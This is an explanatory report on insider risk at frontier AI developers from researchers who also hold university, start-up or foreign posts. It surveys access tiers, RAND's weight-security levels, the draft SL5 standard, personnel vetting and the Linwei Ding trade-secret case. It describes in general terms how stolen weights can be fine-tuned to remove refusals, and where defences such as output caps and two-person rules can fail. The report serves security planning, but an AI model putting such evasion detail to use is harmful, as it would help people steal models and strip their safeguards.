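# Insider risk from dual-affiliated researchers with access to frontier model weights

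## Model weights, insiders and researchers with two employers

Many people who work on the most capable AI models also hold a post at a university, another company or an institution abroad. These arrangements are often open and welcome, and they benefit research. They raise a security question when the person also has access to the company's model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without its developer. The companies at issue are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day.

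### What a copy of the weights is worth

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and multiplies them by its weights in layer after layer to predict what text comes next. The weights start out random. In training, the model makes a prediction, and the training program measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Repeating this over a vast body of text takes months on many thousands of specialised chips. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. This training is expensive, but the files that store the resulting weights are small. At two bytes per weight, a model with a trillion weights fills two terabytes, about the capacity of a consumer hard drive.

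Someone who steals a model's weights pays only for the machines to run it, not for its training. The greater safety concern is that the thief also escapes the developer's controls by running the copy on private machines. Customers normally reach a closed model through the developer's servers, where the developer can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. The thief can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples, to stop it from refusing requests. This costs a tiny fraction of the original training.

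A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed. A company can make a stolen password useless by changing it, but changing the model on its own servers does not affect a stolen copy. A court can order a known holder to delete the files, but this helps only if the court can reach the holder and the holder has not passed them on. A stolen model does lose commercial value as newer ones appear. For these reasons, RAND, an American research institute, has drawn up a scale of protection for weights, from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against top-priority operations by states.

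### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises, including visitors, contractors and part-time staff as well as permanent employees. Insider risk is the chance that an insider uses that access to cause harm deliberately, or causes it through carelessness.

A malicious insider causes harm deliberately, whether for money, out of grievance or conviction, or to benefit another employer. A coerced insider acts under pressure, for example from a blackmailer or a government that threatens relatives. A careless insider intends no harm but may, for example, copy work files to a university-managed laptop, from which a third party steals them.

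A second affiliation affects the risk from malicious, coerced and careless insiders differently. It can give a malicious insider somewhere to use stolen weights. Someone coercing an insider could threaten the loss of a salary or laboratory that the second institution provides. A careless insider has two sets of devices and accounts, and perhaps the academic habit of sharing work in progress with colleagues. Whether people with two posts steal more often than people with one is an empirical question that these mechanisms alone do not settle.

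### The forms of dual affiliation

A dual-affiliated researcher works for a frontier developer and also holds a role at another institution, whether disclosed or not. An undisclosed affiliation is a second role, contract or funding source that the researcher has not reported to an employer that requires disclosure. A researcher can therefore have disclosed everything to a university and nothing to a company, or the reverse.

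The most visible case is the professor with a part-time company post. Jitendra Malik, a longtime Berkeley professor, joined Facebook's AI laboratory in 2018 and, according to Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights*, spent most of his time there while still advising students. Both employers know about such a post, and usually everyone in the field does too, but the employers' claims can conflict. A university wants its students to publish and may claim what its professors invent, while a company wants secrecy and claims what its staff invent, so an idea the professor has on a free evening could belong to either. Sometimes professors instead take leave to work for the company full time while the university holds their position. BCG's *How universities lead AI research* notes that Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, remains on leave from a physics professorship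 at Johns Hopkins.

In the reverse arrangement, a scientist works mainly for a company and holds an adjunct chair, a university title that brings some teaching and little or no pay. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, came close to this in 2018, when he spent 80% of his time at the company, though his professorship at New York University was more than an adjunct one. Here too, both employers know about the arrangement, but the university has less reason to ask questions because it is not the main employer. The scientist owes the company confidentiality and owes doctoral students frank advice, and those students may not have signed any agreement with the company.

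Visiting students and fellows stay for a few months, then return to a supervisor or move to a competitor. The company and the university both know of the visit, but the supervisor may know little about the project. A student needs publishable results for a thesis and may have promised not to disclose the most interesting ones. Such ties are common. *The Elephant in the Room* (Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues, 2023) checked the CVs of 681 authors from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language processing. Among the student authors with information online, 74% had held an industry scholarship or internship.

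An outside evaluator works for a non-profit, a university or a government body and tests a developer's model under contract, often before release. The developer and the evaluator's employer know about the contract, but the public may not. The evaluator's duty to warn about dangers conflicts with the promise to keep the developer's secrets. An evaluator who tests models for two rival companies must keep both companies' secrets.

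Some employees also found or advise another firm. The second firm and its investors know about the role, but the developer knows only if the employee reports it, as employment contracts commonly require. Advice to a start-up draws on whatever the adviser has learned, and even an honest adviser will find it hard to separate general expertise from an employer's secrets.

The last arrangement is an unreported foreign contract, which the foreign institution knows about but the developer does not. The contract may promise the foreign institution a share of the researcher's time, or rights in the results, that the developer believes it has already bought. Some of these contracts come from foreign talent recruitment programmes, state-backed schemes that offer researchers posts, money or laboratories in return for work in or for the sponsoring state. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer with undisclosed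 ties to Chinese technology companies, is the best-known example of hidden roles at an AI company. A foreign post can be reported and harmless, but if the researcher hides it, the developer cannot adjust that person's access in response, as it can in all the open arrangements.

### Five levels of access

How much harm any of these people could do depends on what they can access. An access tier is a defined level of access to a model, and five tiers are enough for most purposes.

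| Access tier | What the person can do | Typical research use |
|---|---|---|
| Querying a model | Send inputs to a released model and read its outputs | Tests of accuracy, bias or persuasion; studies of AI at work |
| Using an unreleased model | Do the same with a model the public cannot yet reach | Safety tests before release |
| Reading internal activations | See the numbers the model computes while it produces an answer | Studies of how a model represents facts or plans |
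| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on chosen examples | Tests of how easily safeguards come off |
| Moving the weights | Copy the weight files to another place | Rarely needed for research; used to set up and run the model |

Second-tier access is already a privilege. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, observes that researchers at OpenAI work with models months ahead of the public ones. But using such a model is very different from having a copy of its weights. In each of the first four tiers, the developer's own machines can do the computing and send back only what the researcher asked for, such as an answer, a table of activations or a score. Even fine-tuning, which produces new weights, can leave them on the developer's servers.

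Most research questions can be studied within these limits. Since May 2026, Google and Anthropic have hired three prominent economics professors who study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. An economist of work needs a capable model and perhaps records of how people use it, but not the weight files. Someone who studies a model's inner workings needs activations, a lot of computing power and sometimes the ability to alter an activation and watch what changes. A developer can supply all of these through a controlled interface. The people who need to move weights are mostly engineers who install a model in a new data centre or repair the software that serves it. Even they may need only permission to start a program that reads the weights, which is narrower than permission to copy them out.

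The tiers describe the access a task requires, but a company in a hurry may grant more to save time. The lower tiers also carry some risk, because a person with enough queries can collect a model's answers and train a weaker imitation on them, though this is a smaller loss than losing the original.

Developers can guard the top tier by limiting what each person can do. Compartmentalization restricts each person to the information their own task needs, and a two-person rule requires two authorised people to approve or carry out a sensitive action. Developers can also use personnel vetting, which checks someone's identity, history, ties and conduct before access begins. Continuous vetting carries on afterwards instead of waiting for a review every few years. Every such check produces false positives, meaning that it flags some innocent people. If the base rate, here the share of insiders who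 mean harm, is tiny, even an accurate check will flag mostly innocent people. US export law makes nationality relevant because it treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". An organisation that handles such technology may write a technology control plan stating who can reach it and under what safeguards.

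### How common dual affiliation is

In 2018 Facebook was openly promoting its "dual affiliation" programme, which let professors do research for the company and their universities at the same time. GeekWire reported that the programme had just expanded to the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford. LeCun said the company took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive about IP". Facebook also gave the universities millions of dollars and planned to support doctoral students. Axios reported that a dozen or more AI researchers held dual roles at Facebook.

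Ben Recht of Berkeley and two co-authors objected at the time that the arrangement harmed students and held back research, and Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, preferred an even split of time to an 80–20 one. Security hardly came up because Facebook's laboratory did not try to restrict its findings, so a part-time professor had less secret material to take. That reasoning does not apply to frontier developers that keep their best weights secret.

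There appears to be no public count of people who hold a second post and have access to a frontier developer's weights. The available figures measure related things, and the largest come from author lists. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, classified the affiliations on 58,687 papers on language processing. At least one author had an industry affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Abdalla and colleagues found a much lower share in the same field, though it rose steeply from 5% of papers in 2017 to 14% in 2022. Much of the gap comes from different definitions. Abdalla and colleagues searched for the 100 largest technology companies on the New York Stock Exchange's list, which may leave out private firms such as OpenAI, while Bosten and Kleinberg looked for any for-profit company.

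Neither percentage measures how many people have two employers, because a paper by one professor and one company engineer counts as industry-affiliated even though each has a single job. Bosten and Kleinberg cite a 2021 study by Hottenrott and colleagues that measures this more directly, using 22 million articles across the sciences. Among authors who listed more than one affiliation, under 5% in every discipline combined a university with a company, though the study left more than a fifth of the affiliations unclassified. Joint work between academics and company researchers may also be rarer than the headline shares suggest. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, examined AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that the two groups wrote together significantly less often than random pairing of authors would produce.

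Payroll records give the best direct measure of dual employment. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publications to US Census Bureau employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. Among those whose main job was at a university, the share with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021. The share of AI scientists' total earnings from second jobs in industry rose from 6.3% to 7.6% over the same periods. The rate of holding several jobs did not change among scientists in general.

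Roughly one academic AI researcher in nine had a second job, but this figure both overcounts and undercounts dual affiliation with AI companies. It includes second jobs of any kind, most of them presumably not with frontier developers. As Akcigit and colleagues point out, it excludes consulting income, which employers report on different tax forms. It also excludes anyone who earns more from the company than from the university, which would rule out most people in LeCun's position, and a professor on unpaid leave would be counted as having one job. The data end in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT.

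Professors interviewed for Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) disagreed about whether part-time joint posts had since become rarer. One at New York University thought they had, because companies now offer millions of dollars for a full-time commitment. If so, full-time work during a leave of absence may be replacing the open part-time post of 2018.

Reports from July 2026 fit that reading. The Information, a technology news outlet, published a story by Laura Bratton on AI laboratories hiring away professors of computer science, economics and philosophy. The Chinese site Wallstreetcn summarised it in an article by 张, *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top US professors leave in batches to join OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI giants"), which lists four academics who had joined Meta, Anthropic or Google DeepMind since March. One had gone on academic leave.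 It was still unclear whether another would keep teaching or take full leave, so even a publicly named hire's university status could be unknown. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected most colleagues on leave to stay in industry. That agrees with the payroll data, in which about 70% of AI researchers who left universities were still in industry within five years.

Four leading AI companies employ at least 80 current or former professors, according to the only overall figure in circulation for 2026. 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026) ("AI speeds up science and is hollowing out the universities"), a Chinese technology report of 30 July, attributes the figure to a rough count by the American magazine The Atlantic. The count covers professors at the companies at one moment, whatever year they arrived, and includes both those who gave up their chairs and those who kept them. The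 number of professors with two live posts must therefore be lower than the full total, by an unknown amount. The count also excludes students, fellows, outside evaluators and company scientists with adjunct titles, and a researcher who hides a second contract would not show up as dual-affiliated in any of these figures.

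## What threat analyses say an insider could do and what limits it

There is no count of the dual-affiliated researchers who can access a frontier developer's weights, but security specialists have worked out what someone with that access could do and which barriers would stop them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) found only one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, so the specialists' conclusions rest on engineering and on experience with protecting other kinds of secrets.

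### RAND's five security levels

The 2024 report lists 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, from stolen passwords to armed break-ins. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and RAND then matched each class with the defences that would probably stop it.

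| Level | Attackers the defences should stop | Examples of limits on insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | A log of who opened the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying; few people with access; approval by several people |
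| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | A hardware limit on outgoing data; no phones or laptops near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody alone with the system; at most 50 gigabytes out of the isolated network each month |

RAND's security levels first cover insider threats at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes these threats from SL2, but counts them among the biggest risks for a company at that level. At SL2, an entire development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to another server to work on them. The company records this access and copying, which would help it identify a thief afterwards.

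At SL3, nobody may read the weight files directly, because anyone who can read a file can copy it. RAND suggests that a company instead offer a narrow set of reviewed functions, such as text in and text out, or let researchers run any code on a server that tightly limits the rate of output. For the most flexible work, the company can provide a sealed room with no network connection and bar people from taking electronic devices in or out. Copying the full weights, for instance to set up a new data centre, requires approval each time from several people, including a senior executive.

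RAND also advises companies to cut the number of people with access. It would allow at most 100 people to run their own code on the output-limited server, 50 to use the sealed room and 20 to make copies. A smaller group gives an outsider fewer people to bribe or threaten, and fewer accounts to hijack. Everyone with access to the weights would go through extensive screening every six months.

These round numbers hide a sharp disagreement among the experts. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND answers that restrictive interfaces ease the trade-off, since a hundred people who can only send code to a locked-down server pose less danger than a hundred who can open the files. For dual-affiliated researchers, the advice on interfaces is more useful than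 the advice on headcount, because a part-time professor rarely needs to be among the 20 people who can copy weights but may well need the output-limited server.

### Bribery, extortion and planted candidates

An outside organisation that wants an insider can recruit someone who already works at the company or get its own candidate hired. RAND's experts estimated the chance that a single operation of either kind would bring the attacker closer to the weights at an average technology company with SL1 defences. For the most capable attackers in the class that includes crime syndicates, they put bribery and extortion at 60% to 80% each, and planting a candidate at no more than 20%. The estimate for planting a candidate rose to between 40% and 60% for a leading state group on an ordinary operation, and above 80% for a top-priority state operation.

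By these estimates, many attackers could bribe an employee, but planting one takes resources closer to a state's. A hidden foreign contract could be part of either approach, as a way to pay an existing employee or as the tie that a planted candidate conceals.

A score of 70% for bribery would be the estimated chance that an operation succeeds, not the share of employees who would take a bribe. Attackers usually begin by looking for people with access who seem vulnerable, so one operation can pass over many loyal employees to find one who might cooperate. The scores are also rough. RAND calls them a "center of mass" of opinion, and its experts disagreed much more about attacks that target people than about ordinary hacking.

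### Weight enclaves and the cap on outgoing data

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach Security Level 5 (SL5). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of security engineers and strategists, wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. The group says on its project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that current best practice still falls short, whatever level individual companies say they meet. It published the first draft of a technical standard in March 2026. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The contributors they thank include staff from Anthropic and OpenAI.

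In this design, the company builds a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, and uses it to develop, train and run its most sensitive models. Within that network it sets up weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated areas for the weights and the machines that must read them. All training, fine-tuning, running of the model and study of its internal activations take place inside an enclave.

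Only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature can run in an enclave. Nobody can open a coding session there to experiment. The AI chips are also supposed to decrypt the weights internally, so even an engineer in full control of the surrounding computer cannot read them. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the chips on sale do not yet fully provide this protection.

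The last technical barrier is a limit on how much data can leave the enclave. Hardware enforces it, so it holds even if an insider defeats every other defence and nobody notices. Each company would set the limit according to the size of its models and the attackers it expects.

Suppose, for illustration, that the weights fill 2,000 gigabytes and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day. A thief who had the whole allowance would need 200 days to get the file out. Legitimate output would normally use much of the allowance. If it used nine-tenths, the thief would have 1 gigabyte a day and would need about five and a half years.

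The calculation is too optimistic in one respect, because a thief may not need the whole file. A less precise copy of the weights can work almost as well, and part of a model may be useful without the rest. RAND advises companies to assume that the useful copy is at least ten times smaller than the file. In the example, a copy one-tenth the size would be 200 gigabytes and would take 20 days to steal instead of 200. Under RAND's stricter SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month, the same theft would take four months.

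RAND's experts argued heatedly over caps of this kind. Some considered them an excellent defence that legitimate users would hardly notice, and others thought them both ineffective and very disruptive. How well a cap works depends partly on what the model is used for. Thiergart and colleagues say the method assumes that the model is much larger than the output that has to cross the boundary. Their main case is a company that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, which produces far less outgoing data than serving the public.

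The cap also applies only to data sent by cable. Large authorised transfers between enclaves go on encrypted drives, which someone could try to steal, so the standard has to rely on guards, locked doors and paired staff to protect them. The cap can't protect ideas either. According to a later RAND report, algorithmic insights, meaning the methods behind a model, can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A researcher who works at both a company and a university also carries these insights in memory from one to the other.

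### Dual authorisation and the five personnel tiers

The SL5 standard uses the term "dual authorisation" for the two-person rule. Companies decide which actions need it, with emphasis on those involving the weights or their encryption keys. At least one of the two people must belong to the top personnel tier. Thiergart and colleagues want the computer system to enforce the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic secret so that neither person can act alone. They consider this especially important because private companies are limited in what they can find out about their staff.

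The standard assigns every position to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the position is to the weights and critical systems. The March draft defines SenL-1 and SenL-5 but leaves much of the definition of the levels between them to a separate framework document.

| Tier | Vetting | Monitoring | Rescreening | What staff must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form and baseline checks | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Every 18 months | Confidentiality agreement; notice of monitoring |
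| SenL-2 | Disclosure form; deeper checks | As for SenL-1 | Between 13 and 18 months | As for SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; deeper checks | More intensive | Between 13 and 18 months | Also reports foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds verified interviews with the person and referees | More intensive | Between 13 and 18 months | Also gives notice of travel; acknowledges dual authorisation |
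| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | As for SenL-4 | Intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems | Every 13 months | Also follows custodian rules; restrictions after leaving |

The standard limits second jobs starting at SenL-3, well before a person has custody of the weights, but does not ban them outright. Everyone, even at SenL-1, fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, which asks about past employers and foreign contacts. The form gives dual-affiliated researchers a clear place to report the second post, but a dishonest researcher can leave it out, and a company that relies on lawful private sources may not find the omission.

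People are also rescreened when they move to a role that requires a higher tier or when monitoring turns up a warning sign. Even so, 13 months is a surprisingly long interval for weight custodians. RAND wanted extensive screening every six months at SL3, two levels lower. The more intensive monitoring at SenL-5, a form of continuous vetting, may compensate for the longer interval, but the draft does not explain the difference. More frequent screening would also produce more false positives.

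Thiergart and colleagues describe the tiers as the strongest feasible private version of government clearances, but doubt that this is enough. They leave open whether companies need government help, how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and how much monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws permit. A person's tier does not depend on nationality, unlike access under the technology control plans that companies write under export law.

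AI companies may get some government help with personnel security. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. The memorandum listed personnel vetting as one form of assistance. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national programme in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, covering personnel security as well as hardware, software and facilities.

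### The arithmetic of fewer people and two approvals

A second illustrative calculation shows why the analysts emphasise headcount and dual authorisation. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being hostile, independently of everyone else. If 1,000 people can each move the weights alone, the expected number of hostile insiders is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. With 50 people, the expected number is 0.05 and the chance of at least one is about 5%.

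Now suppose that moving the weights takes two people, so a theft needs a hostile pair. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that both members of a given pair are hostile is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. A group of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs, so the expected number of hostile pairs is about 0.5. A group of 50 has 1,225 pairs, and the expected number is about 0.0012.

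Cutting the group from 1,000 to 50 reduces the expected number of lone thieves 20-fold and the expected number of hostile pairs about 400-fold. A two-person rule achieves much less in a group of 1,000 than most people would guess, because the chance that at least two members are hostile is still about 26%. They would still have to find each other and arrange to approve the same action, which a company can make harder by assigning approvers at random.

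These figures assume that insiders are recruited independently, which is not true when one sponsor recruits both. A state that has recruited one insider can ask that person which colleagues are short of money or unhappy at work. It can also use the same intermediary again, and the two insiders don't have to find each other on their own. Suppose a sponsor with one insider among the 50 has a 1 in 10 chance of recruiting another. That adds about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 expected hostile pairs, four times the figure under independence.

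A two-person rule can fail when both people share an outside affiliation. Two researchers from one university laboratory may depend on the same supervisor or foreign grant, and anyone who can put pressure on one can probably put pressure on the other. It would make sense for a company to avoid pairing such people, but it can do so only if they have disclosed the connection. The rule can also fail with a single hostile insider if the other person approves requests without reading them.

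### How experts rank vetting against other work

A broader study, *AI Security Priorities*, suggests how highly people in the field prioritize vetting. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) held structured interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, then refined the results at a workshop. More than 20 experts contributed. They ranked possible areas of work by importance and by cost-effectiveness, and specialists then wrote a detailed analysis of each priority area.

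Personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities is one of the priority areas, in a group that calls for cooperation between governments and companies. The experts did not rate it among the ten most important areas. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a computer is working on it, came fourth, and a tamper-resistant module for storing weights came eighth. Both would limit what a hostile employee could do, even if nobody had identified that employee. The list covered all of AI security, including AI agents and faulty code, so vetting's absence from the top ten does not mean the experts dismissed it.

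Several of the paper's authors have declared commercial interests in its advice. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, which sells security testing, assessments and audits to AI developers and governments. Lahav and Omer Nevo co-founded the company and own shares in it. Standards for security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness, and protocols for auditing AI companies ranked seventh for importance, so Irregular could profit if governments and companies follow the paper's advice. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author, Everett Smith, co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and a framework for managing the risks of agents ranked in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness.

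RAND had independent reviewers check whether these interests had influenced the method or the recommendations, and gave them the full disclosure beforehand. None of the declared businesses provides background checks, so commercial interest probably does not explain why vetting is on the list. Commercial interest could, however, have helped testing and audits rank above vetting.

Agreement between *AI Security Priorities*, RAND's 2024 report and the SL5 standard is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the three works draw on one fairly small professional circle. Lahav and Sella Nevo co-wrote both the RAND report and *AI Security Priorities*. Vijay Bolina, formerly head of security at Google DeepMind, advised RAND, contributed to the SL5 standard and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*.

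### The cost to research

Controls this strict slow the work they protect. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, RAND's experts argued most over those that would damage productivity, collaboration and company culture. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings does not meet even SL3, because it gives the user full access to the weights.

Thiergart and colleagues reply that the strictest rules need to apply only inside the enclaves. In the rest of the isolated network, AI systems and researchers can run experimental code without full human review, as long as it stays in a confined environment. When a task needs a lot of data from the model, the company can run it inside the enclave and send out only the result.

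The illustrative cap of 10 gigabytes a day leaves ample room for text, since 10 gigabytes holds more than a billion words. Internal activations are far bulkier. For example, a model with 100 layers that computes 10,000 numbers per layer for each token (a word or piece of a word), and stores each number in two bytes, would produce 2 megabytes of activations per token. A researcher who exported all of them would use up the company's daily allowance on 5,000 tokens, or about ten pages of text. Analysing the activations inside the enclave and exporting a summary avoids the problem, but the researcher must know in advance what to summarise.

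The reply therefore suits automated research, in which a model proposes experiments and smaller systems carry them out. It is less convincing for a scientist who explores a model by trying one idea after another, because each new piece of enclave code must first be tested and signed. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that the rules may prevent training a model across several distant sites, and they ask for evidence that would let them change the requirements.

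The building rules require every point of access to the isolated network to be in a hardened area called a Red Zone, which only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Taken literally, this would force a company either to give most of its researchers SenL-5 status, which would enlarge the group that RAND wants to shrink, or to have SenL-5 staff escort them all day. A professor who now logs in from a university office would have to travel to the company's premises.

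For now, Thiergart and colleagues want developers only to prepare the buildings, chips and vetting systems that take years to arrange, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. This postpones most of the burden on research, though construction and hardware would still cost money now. Trials may provide firmer evidence of that burden. The team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers, according to *Guy*, a profile of one of the standard's authors by the research programme MATS.

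### How often insiders turn

The share of 1 in 1,000 in the calculations above is an assumption, because interviews and engineering can show which routes are open to a hostile insider but not how many hostile insiders there are. The results change greatly with this share, so the next table repeats the arithmetic, still assuming independence, for shares ten times higher and ten times lower.

| Illustrative share of hostile staff | Hostile insiders among 1,000 | Hostile insiders among 50 | Hostile pairs among 1,000 | Hostile pairs among 50 |
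|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.0012 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000012 |

Giving fewer people access and requiring two people to move the weights help in every row, so a company can adopt both without knowing what share of its staff are hostile. Deciding how much research to give up for them is harder. If 1 in 100 staff were hostile, a company with 1,000 people who could each move the weights alone should expect about ten potential thieves among them. At 1 in 10,000, it would probably have none, and the most expensive controls would be hard to justify on insider risk alone.

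RAND's feasibility scores assume that someone has already launched an operation, so they don't measure how likely that is or whether people with a second affiliation become insider threats more often than their colleagues. Known cases could understate the risk, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public.

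It is also uncertain how well the defences would work. Some of RAND's experts believed that the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Both groups had access to much the same knowledge, so further interviews are unlikely to settle the matter. Narrowing the disagreement will require records of what insiders have done and how their employers found out.

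## Insider cases and leaks at technology companies

The fullest public record of an insider at an AI company comes from the trial of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. Ding took documents about computing infrastructure, not model weights, but his case closely matches the risk from dual-affiliated researchers because he had trusted access at a frontier developer while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies.

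### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on the software that runs Google's supercomputing data centres, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the AI models they supported. His employment agreement barred him from other work directly related to Google's business.

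Prosecutors alleged that Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. By mid-June the head of Rongshu, a young Beijing company, had offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Ding was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined fundraising meetings for Rongshu. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for managing large groups of AI chips, work similar to his job at Google. He did not tell Google about either company. Late in 2023 he also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China match the best computing infrastructure abroad.

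Published figures for what Ding took differ, partly because they count different things. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft* announced the first charges in March 2024, which covered more than 500 files. The 2025 indictment raised this to more than 1,000. The government later gave a total of 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft* gives a lower figure of more than 2,000 confidential pages containing trade secrets, which may leave out less sensitive material. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the machines that hold them and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. They could help a rival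 build a data centre for training models, but they would not let anyone run Google's own models.

Google logged file transfers and regularly checked its security data for suspicious activity, yet it missed these uploads for 19 months. It first noticed a smaller batch that Ding uploaded from China in early December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files or the two companies. According to the Justice Department, he then copied the stolen files to a personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December.

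Three days after the resignation, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing. It cut off his network access and searched the logs of his past activity. The logs had recorded his earlier uploads, but Google found this evidence of the theft only after learning about his second affiliation. Security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's entry badge on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

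### The defence and the lost espionage counts

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. The law requires owners to take reasonable measures to keep trade secrets confidential, and the lawyers said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They also called the company's confidentiality labels incoherent. They said Ding had made personal notes to help him remember his work and, like many people in Silicon Valley, was preparing a start-up before leaving his job. One of them told the jury that being a bad employee is not a crime, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

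The defence also stressed that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them. The Wire China reported that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anyone. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reported that prosecutors relied instead on timing, saying Ding uploaded more Google documents when possible investors in China asked for more technical detail. Expert witnesses for the government testified that the 105 documents at issue would let him skip much of the work of designing an AI supercomputer.

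The jury deliberated for three hours and on 29 January 2026 found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage counts carried heavier penalties. Unlike the theft counts, they also required a connection to a foreign state, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that a foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that it would benefit the Chinese government.

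Prosecutors struggled to connect that intent with the theft. Their evidence that Ding wanted to work with state-controlled bodies came from September and October 2023, months after the main uploads had ended. They argued that he had planned such partnerships from the start, and that his copying of the files to a personal computer in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria doubted that they had presented the December copying to the jury as a theft.

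In June 2026 the judge refused Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial but left the espionage question for later, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge threw out the seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft counts. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

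Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

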